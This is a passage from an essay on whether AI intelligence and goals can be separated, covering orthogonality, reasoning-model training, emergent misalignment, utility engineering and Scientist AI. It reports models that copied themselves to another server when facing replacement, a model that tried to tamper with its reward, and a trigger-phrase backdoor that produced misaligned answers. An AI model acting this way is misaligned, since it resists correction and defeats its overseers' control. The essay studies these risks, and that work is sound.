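Penalizing length also has risks. PPO often includes a small penalty at every token for departing from the original model. DeepSeek-AI points out that these penalties add up over a long response and may stop a model from learning to reason at length. How strongly to discourage length depends on the question and the user. Someone checking the design of a bridge should accept many more tokens than someone adding up a restaurant bill.

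### Is the estimate already there?

Methods that have no value model still use an estimate of value. If 4 of 16 attempts at a question are right, GRPO's average of 0.25 estimates the reward to expect at the start of that question. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a mathematical result that GRPO implicitly computes a "value-like quantity". It adds that other algorithms also do unexpectedly well, so this can't fully explain why such training works. The average doesn't measure whether an attempt is going well half-way through. The training program computes it, and the finished model doesn't have access to it.

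After training, the model keeps a tendency to write whatever usually led to right answers, such as "wait" after a suspicious line of algebra. This tendency guides its search, but it need not include any estimate of how well the search is going, just as a driver who knows her way home can turn left at the church without working out how far she still has to go.

The model may still make such estimates internally. Shen and colleagues trained their value model from a language model with a small new output layer. In one example, its estimate rose when a solution reached some candidate values, and again when it reached the requested term. So an unfinished solution contains enough information for a network to estimate its chance of success. That doesn't show that a reasoning model makes this estimate itself, or uses it to decide what to write. To show that, researchers would have to find the estimate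 inside the model, change it, and see whether the model then abandoned good approaches or persisted with bad ones.

Human text clearly supplied a good deal of the guidance at the start. DeepSeek's model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before its training on rewards began. At that success rate, a group of 16 attempts has about a 93% chance of containing at least one right answer. If right answers had been extremely rare, the model would have had almost nothing to learn from. Heylighen is therefore right that these models depend on guidance absorbed from people.

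The guidance that R1-Zero needed was mostly about how to solve problems, though. DeepSeek didn't reward it for being harmless. That came later, in the training of DeepSeek-R1, with a separate reward based on 106,000 prompts and responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% owed nothing to that reward. (The original text was full of people's moral opinions, so this doesn't prove that a model could have learned to reason from text without any.)

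On this evidence, a reasoning model needs guidance, but the guidance doesn't have to come from a separate estimate of value. Such an estimate makes learning more efficient when attempts are scarce, and for very long tasks the gain could be large enough to make the estimate necessary in practice. It is still unclear whether models form a similar estimate on their own.

Even a good estimate doesn't remove the need for an objective. *Unlocking the Critic* describes how researchers trained a value model against a program that checked answers, then froze the value model and used its estimates as the only reward for a reasoning model. The reasoning model at first did better than one trained on the checked answers, but then lost its gains. This is probably because the frozen estimates contained errors that the reasoning model could exploit to score well.

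## Can a highly capable agent have any final goal?

Training can push a reasoning model towards a slightly wrong objective, such as a frozen value model's estimates. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis goes much further, holding that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. In this dispute "values" mostly means final goals, though Heylighen, who rejects the thesis for language models, also uses the word for moral values and for what guides a search.

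### What the thesis claims

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, and claims that nearly every point on it describes a possible agent. The exceptions include very simple systems, which may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and minds that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis is false if taken literally. No agent could function well if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. He excludes such goals, along with goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. The goal could even be impossible to achieve, such as disproving a basic rule of logic.

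People use the orthogonality thesis to support three different claims: that agents with strange goals are possible, that they are as easy to build as any others, and that they are likely. The first two can be true even if the third is false. For example, soup made from sardines and custard is possible and about as easy to make as leek soup, but hardly anyone will ever make it.

Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. He adds in a footnote that it might be hard to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligent part. He also thinks some goals are easier to build in than others. For example, it would take less work to make an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

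*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers wrongly move from the first claim to the others. In an informal poll by its author, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. These polls are tiny, but they suggest that the name "orthogonality" misleads many people into thinking the thesis means "uncorrelated".

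The assumption that all possible goals are equally likely matters because people often use it to argue that a superintelligent machine will almost certainly have an unsafe goal, since only a tiny fraction of possible goals would be safe for humans. This would be right if the goal were picked at random. Most random mixtures of the things in a kitchen are inedible, but most dinners are fine because cooks are trying to make something edible. Whether AI developers can aim as well as cooks do depends on their training methods, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

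### Could such an agent exist?

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about its surroundings and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. AIXI works with any reward signal, so in theory an extremely capable agent can have any measurable goal, although no computer could run AIXI.

To extend this argument to real machines, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like designer with some goal G. The designer tries to build a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G as well as possible. If the designer would succeed, then such a machine can exist, even though the designer can't. Anyone who denies this has to say that, for some goal G, every possible designer would fail, including a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive.

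Armstrong adds that a whole society can count as an agent. Suppose a powerful being threatened to destroy a country unless it counted the grains of sand on Boracay. The country would found sand-counting institutes and staff them with its best engineers, and the engineers would not become less clever. However, the country would be counting to survive, so counting would be an instrumental goal.

He answers by putting the threat and the threatened party inside one machine. A simple part measures how much sand the machine has counted and punishes a much cleverer part when progress is slow. The clever part's only goal is to avoid punishment, but the machine as a whole counts sand. This is less convincing for very capable machines, because the clever part might find it easier to fool the simple part than to count. Armstrong admits a similar weakness in his proposal to have a committee of human-level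 AIs oversee a superintelligent one, which fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

He has a better argument, which uses what he calls an oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing except answer questions accurately. If we could build one, we could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Anyone who denied that this could work would have to hold that a machine can predict the results of its actions only while it has certain goals.

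Heylighen could object that the human-level AI would still have to know which options to ask about, just as a person has to know what to type into a search engine. Even a perfect oracle wouldn't help if the AI never thought of the best plan. But people with all sorts of goals, from firefighters to serial killers, come up with sensible options, and Armstrong argues that we could probably give a human-level AI any goal that a human has ever had, which is already a wide range.

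Armstrong mostly argues against the view that every superintelligence we design would end up with one of a few goals. If that were true, designers who noticed their machine's goals drifting and did everything they could to prevent it would nearly always fail. He doesn't claim to have proved that we could build a superintelligent agent with any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that goals and intelligence might still be strongly related even if the extreme view is wrong.

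### Why the thesis doesn't need Hume

If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, then no amount of learning could give a machine a new final goal unless it already had a suitable desire. That would help the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- A machine might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do.
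- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would move it.
- It might work so differently from us that it had nothing much like human beliefs or desires.

Bostrom can say this because he defines intelligence only as skill at reaching goals. Even Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, could have that skill. Armstrong uses the same kind of definition and suggests that "efficiency" might be a better word. He says that "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, while "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous.

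The definition clarifies what the dispute is about, though it can't show that the skill exists separately from good values in any real mind. A machine that can reliably get whatever it is after is equally powerful whether or not philosophers call it rational. The definition also means that anyone who uses the thesis to argue that AI is dangerous must show that this narrow kind of skill is enough to make it so.

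### One argument, two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, dispute the usual argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. As they set it out, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each uses the word "intelligence" in a different sense. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a much higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at pursuing a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about two different things.

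Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can question their goals and sometimes change them, and a superintelligent machine should be at least as able to. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs that play Go at a superhuman level are no threat, because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and recognize that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a machine that can do that would never ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

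They illustrate this by listing thoughts that an imaginary "AlphaGo+++" might have. They say that, according to people who warn about AI, the system could think "The more I dominate the world, the better my chances to achieve my goals." But it apparently couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They say the line between these two kinds of thought seems arbitrary.

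Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could consider every thought on the list, because it could think about anything that we can, but it might reject some of them. More intelligence wouldn't make it more likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. And if "better" means "likely to win more games of Go", keeping a promise isn't always better than breaking it.

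Häggström allows that the machine could also reflect on its final goal. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by its current standard, the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal would nearly always produce more of them, so it would keep that goal. It would change its goal, however, if doing so led to more paperclips, for example if a more powerful machine offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for the change and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found otherwise.

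This answers the charge of equivocation. A machine can understand a great deal about ethics and about itself, and still use all of that understanding to make paperclips. But Häggström assumes a machine that has one clear final goal and judges everything else by it. He notes that people, by contrast, often try one aim after another until something suits them, which he attributes to confusion about what they want. An AI that learned from human writing might be just as confused, and then we couldn't use his argument to predict what it would do after reflecting. He also can't assume without argument that "better" always means "better for the machine's goal", since some philosophers think the word has another meaning.

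### Would a very rational mind see what is worth wanting?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a machine that knows calculus, chemistry and human psychology might also work out that suffering is bad and paperclips don't matter. According to this argument, it would then stop harming people to make paperclips.

Häggström points out that moral realism alone wouldn't be enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and discovering it would have to make the agent act on it. He calls these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If someone gives each claim a 60% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.6³, or about 22%. Philosophers disagree about all three, so nobody should put much weight on the exact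 figures, but a person can find each claim fairly plausible and still doubt that all three are true.

A realist might reply that we already accept the second claim for mathematics. An intelligent enough machine will find out that there are infinitely many primes, whatever its goals are. But a machine that makes a mistake in mathematics usually runs into a contradiction eventually. A machine that cared only about paperclips might never contradict itself, so it isn't clear what would alert it to a mistake.

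Armstrong lists scientists who ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and includes Shirō Ishii among those who did real evil. This is good evidence that brilliance in science doesn't guarantee decency, but it doesn't settle whether a highly capable agent can have any final goal. A realist can answer that none of these men was nearly as intelligent as the machines in question, and that even a person who knows what is right often fails to do it.

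Even if the realist's objection succeeded, it would offer little reassurance. In a later book that Häggström discusses, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this morality might convert all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't advocate it.

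Häggström admits that his argument partly depends on the realist being wrong. He had said that if a machine gave up paperclips for something worthier, paperclips had never been its final goal. This assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind, which the Tall Order would rule out for an intelligent enough machine. He is sceptical about the Tall Order, and concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

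### Between free and fixed

Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, also describes a position between the two extremes. As a machine reflects and learns, its goal might move, like a marble on the ground. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the ground is flat and the marble stays more or less where someone puts it. If the Tall Order is true, there is a single valley and every marble ends up at the bottom. The intermediate possibility is that there are several valleys. Designers couldn't choose just any goal, but they could try to start the machine on a slope that leads to a good one.

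Some critics of orthogonality call a related view obliqueness, because an oblique line is neither parallel to another line nor at right angles to it. They think that becoming more intelligent changes an agent's values as well as improving its beliefs, so the two can't be neatly separated.

Intelligence and values aren't entirely independent, because weak reasoners tend to have inconsistent preferences. Suppose a simple trading program prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay 10p for each swap it likes. A dealer can swap its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple, leaving it 30p poorer. A more capable program would detect the loss and make its preferences consistent, but it could do so by ranking any of the three fruits first.

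An agent may also learn that the terms of its goal don't refer to anything real. If a medieval physician had built a machine to keep everyone's four humours in balance, the machine would find, as it learned modern medicine, that nothing in the body matches the theory. It might then decide to keep people healthy, keep them calm, or hold the levels of four real fluids equal, which would kill them. Its new knowledge would force it to revise its goal but wouldn't determine which revision it should make.

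Both examples count against the claim that intelligence and goals have no relationship. They barely weaken the claim that agents with strange goals are possible, because someone could still give a clever machine one that was consistent and stated in accurate terms. The obliqueness view is more useful for thinking about machines that learn their goals and their knowledge at the same time.

### Heylighen on language models

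Language models learn knowledge and values together because human writing mixes facts with judgements. Heylighen bases his objection on this. He thinks a plausible answer has to be both correct and acceptable to readers. The same learned patterns therefore supply a model's knowledge and its values, so the two can't be changed independently.

He gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". It is likely to write that this is wrong or evil, and very unlikely to write that it is a kind of motor sport. He then imagines asking a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. It might suggest new alloys or even molecular techniques. But even if some technique could turn living tissue into paperclips, the model would never suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step.

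Heylighen applies this to instrumental goals in general. Bostrom's imagined machine takes a step because it leads to the final goal, whereas a language model takes a step because it is plausible, and plausibility reflects practical experience and common decency as well as usefulness. Heylighen concludes that the user's goal is never the only thing that determines what the model does.

This is a reasonable explanation of why a model that has only learned from human text doesn't usually behave like the paperclip machine, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what such a model can't do. Human writing includes war propaganda and the thoughts of fictional murderers, and a model has to predict these too. If it is given the first half of a villain's speech, for example, a plausible continuation has to stay in character.

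Heylighen also argues that developers have to train models to refuse some requests, because people with bad intentions could ask for a blackmail note or instructions for making a bomb. He admits that users can sometimes get round this training, but finds it reassuring that developers can retrain a model that keeps making moral mistakes. Yet if developers can improve a model's moral answers without ruining its knowledge, they could presumably worsen them in the same way.

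Two things learned together don't have to stay together. A boy who learns French and table manners from his grandmother may lose the manners at boarding school and keep the French. Experiments are needed to find out whether later training can similarly remove a language model's values while leaving its ability to reason.

### Training on bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics or the relationship between people and machines.

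The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and it gave a bored user dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects which questions the researchers chose.

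Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So the flawed code alone wasn't responsible. The effect seems to have depended on the examples implying that the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise. After training, the model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and hardly ever without it. The same network, with the same knowledge, could therefore respond decently or viciously depending on whether the message contained that phrase.

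Other teams found similar effects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and about 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI linked a pattern of activity inside a model to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a misaligned model.

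This result gives some support to the kind of link between knowledge and values that Heylighen describes. Training a model to write bad code also changed its answers to questions about history, boredom and the future of humanity. If its values were stored separately, like the destination in a route planner, the training should have changed only the code it writes. The model seems to have learned from human text that someone who would do one of these things would probably do the others as well.

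But the experiments count against his conclusion that rationality can't be separated from values. A small amount of training changed the values in the models' answers but left much of their ability in place, since they could still understand questions and write fluent answers. Learning everything from human text didn't prevent this change, because the models had learned from that text what a malicious assistant would say.

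The results don't show that a model can have just any final goal. The misaligned models sounded like the villains people often write about, and none developed an arbitrary goal such as counting grains of sand. Most of their answers were still ordinary, even to the selected questions. An agent with a new final goal would presumably be more single-minded, unless it was hiding the goal. The experiments also mostly measured what the models wrote, and a model can write that it wants power without pursuing it.

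### Do models have preferences of their own?

We could more easily tell whether training had changed a model's goals if we knew that it had any. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something like a utility function in language models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving some money or a change in the law, and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, because a model might favour whichever option came first.

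They then tried to find scores that would account for the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, and the model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If a model's preferences were circular, as the trading program's were with fruit, no set of scores would fit them well.

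The scores fitted the choices of larger and more capable models better, and those models less often had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Their preferences also became more alike. This could be because intelligent minds converge on the same values, but it may have nothing to do with intelligence as such, since the models had learned from much the same text and their developers had trained them to be similar sorts of assistant.

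Some of the preferences were unwelcome. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued people's lives differently depending on their nationality. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its choices became more like the assembly's, including on pairs of outcomes it hadn't seen in training.

Critics doubt that the method reveals what a model values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in how researchers asked a question could substantially change a model's apparent preferences. They also objected to forcing a choice between two options. Someone forced to choose between saving a stranger in Peru and one in Norway will name one, even if she thinks their lives matter equally. If a model has a slight bias towards one answer, repeating the question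 many times can make the bias look like a firm preference.

Forced choices can still be informative, since noise alone wouldn't explain why the preferences of more capable models are more consistent. But a model could answer consistently because it has learned a consistent picture of what an assistant like itself would say. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models' answers to open questions also agreed more often with the fitted utilities, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't confined to forced choices. A different kind of experiment would be needed to show that a model tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly when nobody has asked it to.

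## Does a capable AI need goals of its own?

If language models never tried to bring about anything unless somebody asked them to, this might not limit what they could do. People could still give them goals, as a driver gives a route planner a destination.

A guide dog steers round a parked van and stops at the kerb because its owner wants to get to the chemist. It also wants its dinner, a goal nobody had to give it. The values in dispute here are final goals, and an agent has a final goal of its own if that goal comes from its own needs or decisions. A route planner has a final goal, but not one of its own. Some philosophers and biologists think that lacking goals of their own keeps machines from being truly intelligent. Some AI researchers see the lack as an advantage and hope to build a machine that reasons well without any goals about the world.

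### Needs and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, who described the regress of contexts, thought human needs prevent it from starting. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that our needs have already organised a situation when we encounter it, so we don't have to start with neutral facts and work out which of them matter. When a thirsty woman walks into a kitchen, she notices the tap and the glasses without first having to dismiss the pattern on the tiles.

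Dreyfus also thought that needs differ from the goals programmers write down. A programmer has to say in advance what counts as success, but people often discover what they needed only when they find it. A man who falls in love comes to need one particular woman, though he wasn't looking for her before they met.

Jaeger and colleagues trace needs back to autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continuously produces and maintains itself. A cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, which help it make more of them, and it dies if this process stops. So the right thing for a cell to do is, at minimum, whatever keeps it alive. What matters to a creature also depends on its body. A paramecium is so small that water is like thick syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a shape that glides.

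Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could fully capture how living things find what is relevant. Their argument applies a version of the regress of contexts to the choice of a heuristic. They conclude that organisms, which do find what is relevant, must be doing something other than computation.

The regress alone doesn't support this conclusion, because a built-in disposition can stop it, and machines can have such dispositions too. Heylighen describes how a swimming bacterium changes direction whenever it senses less food or more poison than a moment ago. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines, and the program could steer a small robot away from poison in much the same way without being alive. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate parts of the process, and claim only that they will never imitate some part of it. But they don't show how large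 that part is, or whether a machine would need it to plan a school or cure a disease.

Heylighen also traces values back to autopoiesis. He counts a cell's membrane as a primitive value system because it lets food in and keeps toxins out. Evolution later added taste and pain, and then the ability to imagine pain, so an animal can avoid a thorn bush without stepping into it first. He thinks AI systems have nothing like this. If the power failed at a data centre, a language model would stop, and the staff would have to restore the supply. In his terms, the model has "acquired preferences", which it got from human text and feedback, but no inherent values.

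### How do chatbots manage without needs?

If only living things can judge relevance, the success of chatbots is puzzling. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that her flight leaves at seven, her passport is at her mother's house and it has started to snow. A good chatbot will ask how far away her mother lives, not what colour the passport is, even though it has no need to catch a flight itself.

Heylighen says that models have got round the problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. In the same way, a man who has lost his sense of taste could cook well from recipes written by people who can taste. But if borrowed values are enough, a machine doesn't need a stake of its own to judge what is relevant. Autopoiesis may then explain where values first came from, but not what a machine needs to use them.

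Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a different answer, which is that the models only imitate intelligence. People have chosen their data, their objective and the computer they run on, so everything they can find is already there in a world that someone else has defined. He lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence. Three of them, reasoning, problem solving and learning, are at least partly open to algorithms, which may even outdo us at them. He thinks algorithms can't handle the other four:

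- using common sense
- setting and adjusting their own goals
- dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
- finding new ways to represent what they know

He expects that if anyone ever creates a general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

Some of these claims have held up poorly as predictions about performance. Jaeger wrote that there are no double-entendres in a system that only manipulates symbols, but by late 2026 chatbots could explain most puns and make up their own, though these were mostly bad. They could also handle vague requests, such as "make this letter less stiff", that nobody had turned into a well-defined problem.

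Heylighen's doubts are better supported for open-ended research. He cites 2026 work by Kirgis and colleagues as an early sign that AI agents still do significantly worse than people at it, even with plenty of computing power. This early evidence can't establish that the limit is permanent, though.

Jaeger could reply that a chatbot that explains a pun is only imitating someone who understands it. But if he can call any success imitation, no performance could be evidence against his claim. The claim would then be about what happens inside a machine and would give no reason to expect the machine to fail at anything.

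Heylighen makes a riskier prediction about behaviour. He thinks AI systems have no motive to deceive us or to preserve themselves, because they have no drive to survive and people select them for usefulness. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite experiments that count against this. In one set, published in 2024, Meinke and colleagues gave language models a goal, then let them find notes saying their developers were about to replace them. In some runs, a model tried to copy itself to another server.

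The researchers had staged the situation, and the model may have been acting out a familiar story. But its behavior didn't require a survival drive, because its instructions gave it a goal that it could pursue only if it kept running. So Heylighen may be right that AI has no needs of its own and still be wrong about how it will behave.

### A scientist that wants nothing

Bengio and colleagues propose separating reasoning from goals in a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. They think an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design would keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions almost entirely to answering questions, and give it no goals about the world.

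By a goal they mean a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. For example, suppose a program learns to forecast rain in a town where it rains on 30% of days. If training penalises both kinds of mistake by the same standard rule, the program does best to say 30%. If its designer doubles the penalties on rainy days, it does best to say

(2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 46%

By their definition, the first program has only a standard of accuracy, while the second has a preference, because its forecasts lean towards rain for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

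Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true.

The machine considers all the plausible theories to avoid overconfidence. Suppose a hospital asks whether a new treatment will do serious harm. Under a theory with 90% of the weight, the chance is 1%, and under a rival with the other 10%, it is 60%. The machine should report 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. If it had used only the more probable theory, it would have reported 1%.

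The system also has to avoid picking up human motives from human text. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that it treat each sentence in its data only as evidence that someone wrote it. The writer might have been telling the truth, lying or mistaken. If a company's brochure says its ladder is safe, Scientist AI would have to consider the company's interest in selling ladders before judging whether the claim is true.

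The system would train on a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers on the world would not change its score. In principle, each question would also have only one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects.

However, some forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. If a trusted system says a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the system says the bank is sound, the bank may survive. Either forecast would be accurate, so we can't choose between them on accuracy. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or its answers have no effect.

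Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have since developed this into a formal safety argument. They argue that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a Predictor could supervise an AI agent. For example, if the agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and another part of the system would allow the installation only if the risks fell within preset limits.

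The guarantee depends on how close a real network can get to the ideal. The 2025 proposal admits that a network with limited computing power will only approximate the correct probabilities, and may miss good theories altogether. It compares the network to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Height stands for how probable a theory is, and unless he visits every spot on the map, he can't be sure he has found every peak.

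### Who chooses the questions?

Scientist AI would still need values to guide its search, because it has to guess where good theories are likely to be. It would also need standards for belief, including a preference for theories that take little computation to use. Bengio and colleagues point out that scientists use chemistry as well as quantum physics because nobody could calculate the behaviour of a large molecule from quantum physics alone. An AI can have this guidance and these standards without wanting anything to happen in the world.

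But the system doesn't decide what to investigate. Bengio and colleagues say that its predictions can be used to design experiments, so science doesn't require an AI agent. One way is to look for the test most likely to show which theory is right. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. A blood test has a 90% chance of coming out positive if the first theory is right, and a 10% chance if the second is. Whatever the result, scientists would then be 90% sure of one theory. If another test had a 50% chance of being positive under both theories, its result wouldn't help them tell which was right.

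A program can make this comparison without caring about the patients. But it might find that an afternoon counting commas in old newspapers would settle more open questions than a year of malaria trials. Someone has to say that malaria matters more, and that some experiments are too dangerous to run however much we would learn from them. The Predictor could estimate what most people would say, but a person or another program would still have to decide to act on the estimate.

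### Why tools become agents

Bengio and colleagues explain how easily someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask what a person would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. The 2026 safety argument doesn't rule this out, since it covers only goals that might arise inside the Predictor. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they accept that preventing misuse also requires laws and treaties.

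A tool AI gives information or advice and leaves the action to people, while an agent AI acts on its own. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people will have strong reasons to turn tool AIs into agents. One of his reasons is economic, since a program that has to wait for a person to approve each share trade will lose money to one that trades at once.

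His other reason is that agents should become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from and what to calculate. A program that learns to recognise tumours from a fixed set of scans will spend much of its time on easy ones. If it can ask for the scans it is least sure about, it should learn faster.

This second argument is a weaker objection to Scientist AI. Asking for a scan to reduce uncertainty is a choice, but it doesn't require the program to care what happens to the patient, just as AlphaZero chooses which positions to examine without any goals outside chess. Choosing what to examine is harder to separate from caring about the patient when the program orders new scans for living patients, because its search for information then affects them. Branwen's economic argument is harder to answer, and Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and countries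 favours AI that is more autonomous.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks success at long tasks goes together with a kind of wanting. In a 2023 post, he argued that to succeed at such tasks, a system has to keep returning to its target when something goes wrong. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that the system acts as though it wants the result, whatever goes on inside it.

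Suppose an AI has to organise a conference in 50 steps, and each step has a 95% chance of going as planned. If it follows a fixed list and can't recover from surprises, its chance of success is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). To do much better, it must find another hall when the first one floods and another speaker when one falls ill, and someone watching it do this would say that it wanted the conference to take place.

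Soares's argument about behaviour is convincing, but it doesn't show that the goal has to be the system's own. The goal of holding the conference still came from the user. Even a route planner wants to reach the harbour in this very weak, behavioural sense, since it finds a new route after a missed turn. His argument does make it unlikely that a pure tool could carry out a long project by itself. If Scientist AI answered one question after another for a program that acted on the answers, the two together would behave as though they wanted something, even if the Predictor alone did not.

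### The reward and the goal

Soares also warns that the target an AI system keeps returning to may not be the one its developers had in mind. Developers usually train a system by rewarding certain results, but Alex Turner argued in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that the system will not necessarily come to want those results or the reward. A reward changes the network by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. For instance, the +1 for a win adjusted AlphaZero's network during training, but the finished program can play without receiving any reward.

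In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not distinguish between them.

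In the coin game, the reward was right, but the program learned something else that happened to coincide with it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from a badly chosen reward, such as rewarding smiles when the developer wants happy users.

Heylighen's own account of evolution contains a similar case. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and had young, but it gave them a taste for sweet things, which is why an animal may eat a sweet fruit that is poisonous. Selecting AI systems for usefulness may likewise produce something other than a wish to be useful. For example, a chatbot might learn to seek its users' approval and flatter them when they need correcting.

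A system could also come to pursue the reward itself. Bengio and colleagues report that one leading developer saw a model try and fail to tamper with its own reward. They add that if a system could seize control of its reward and prevent anyone from switching the system off, doing so would maximize its reward.

The coin game also complicates the idea of a goal of one's own. Nobody told the program to run to the right, and it had no need, like the dog's hunger, that doing so would meet. An AI system can therefore end up with a goal that nobody gave it, even though it has no stake in the result and never decided on anything.

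### Could an AI change its final goals?

An AI might also choose its own goals. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous if it can find its way without help, even though it can't choose where to go. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks this is a weak use of the word. Philosophers reserve it for agents who can choose their own goals, and he argues that a machine could do this.

Totschnig has to answer the argument that Häggström applied to a machine that makes paperclips. According to this argument, a machine that judges everything by its present goal will nearly always see a change of goal as a way to fail. Totschnig objects that this treats the goal as separate from everything the machine believes. Suppose no paper or people are left because the machine has used them all as raw material. It then has to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip if nobody can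 ever use it as one. If it decides that it isn't, it has a reason not to turn the whole world into wire.

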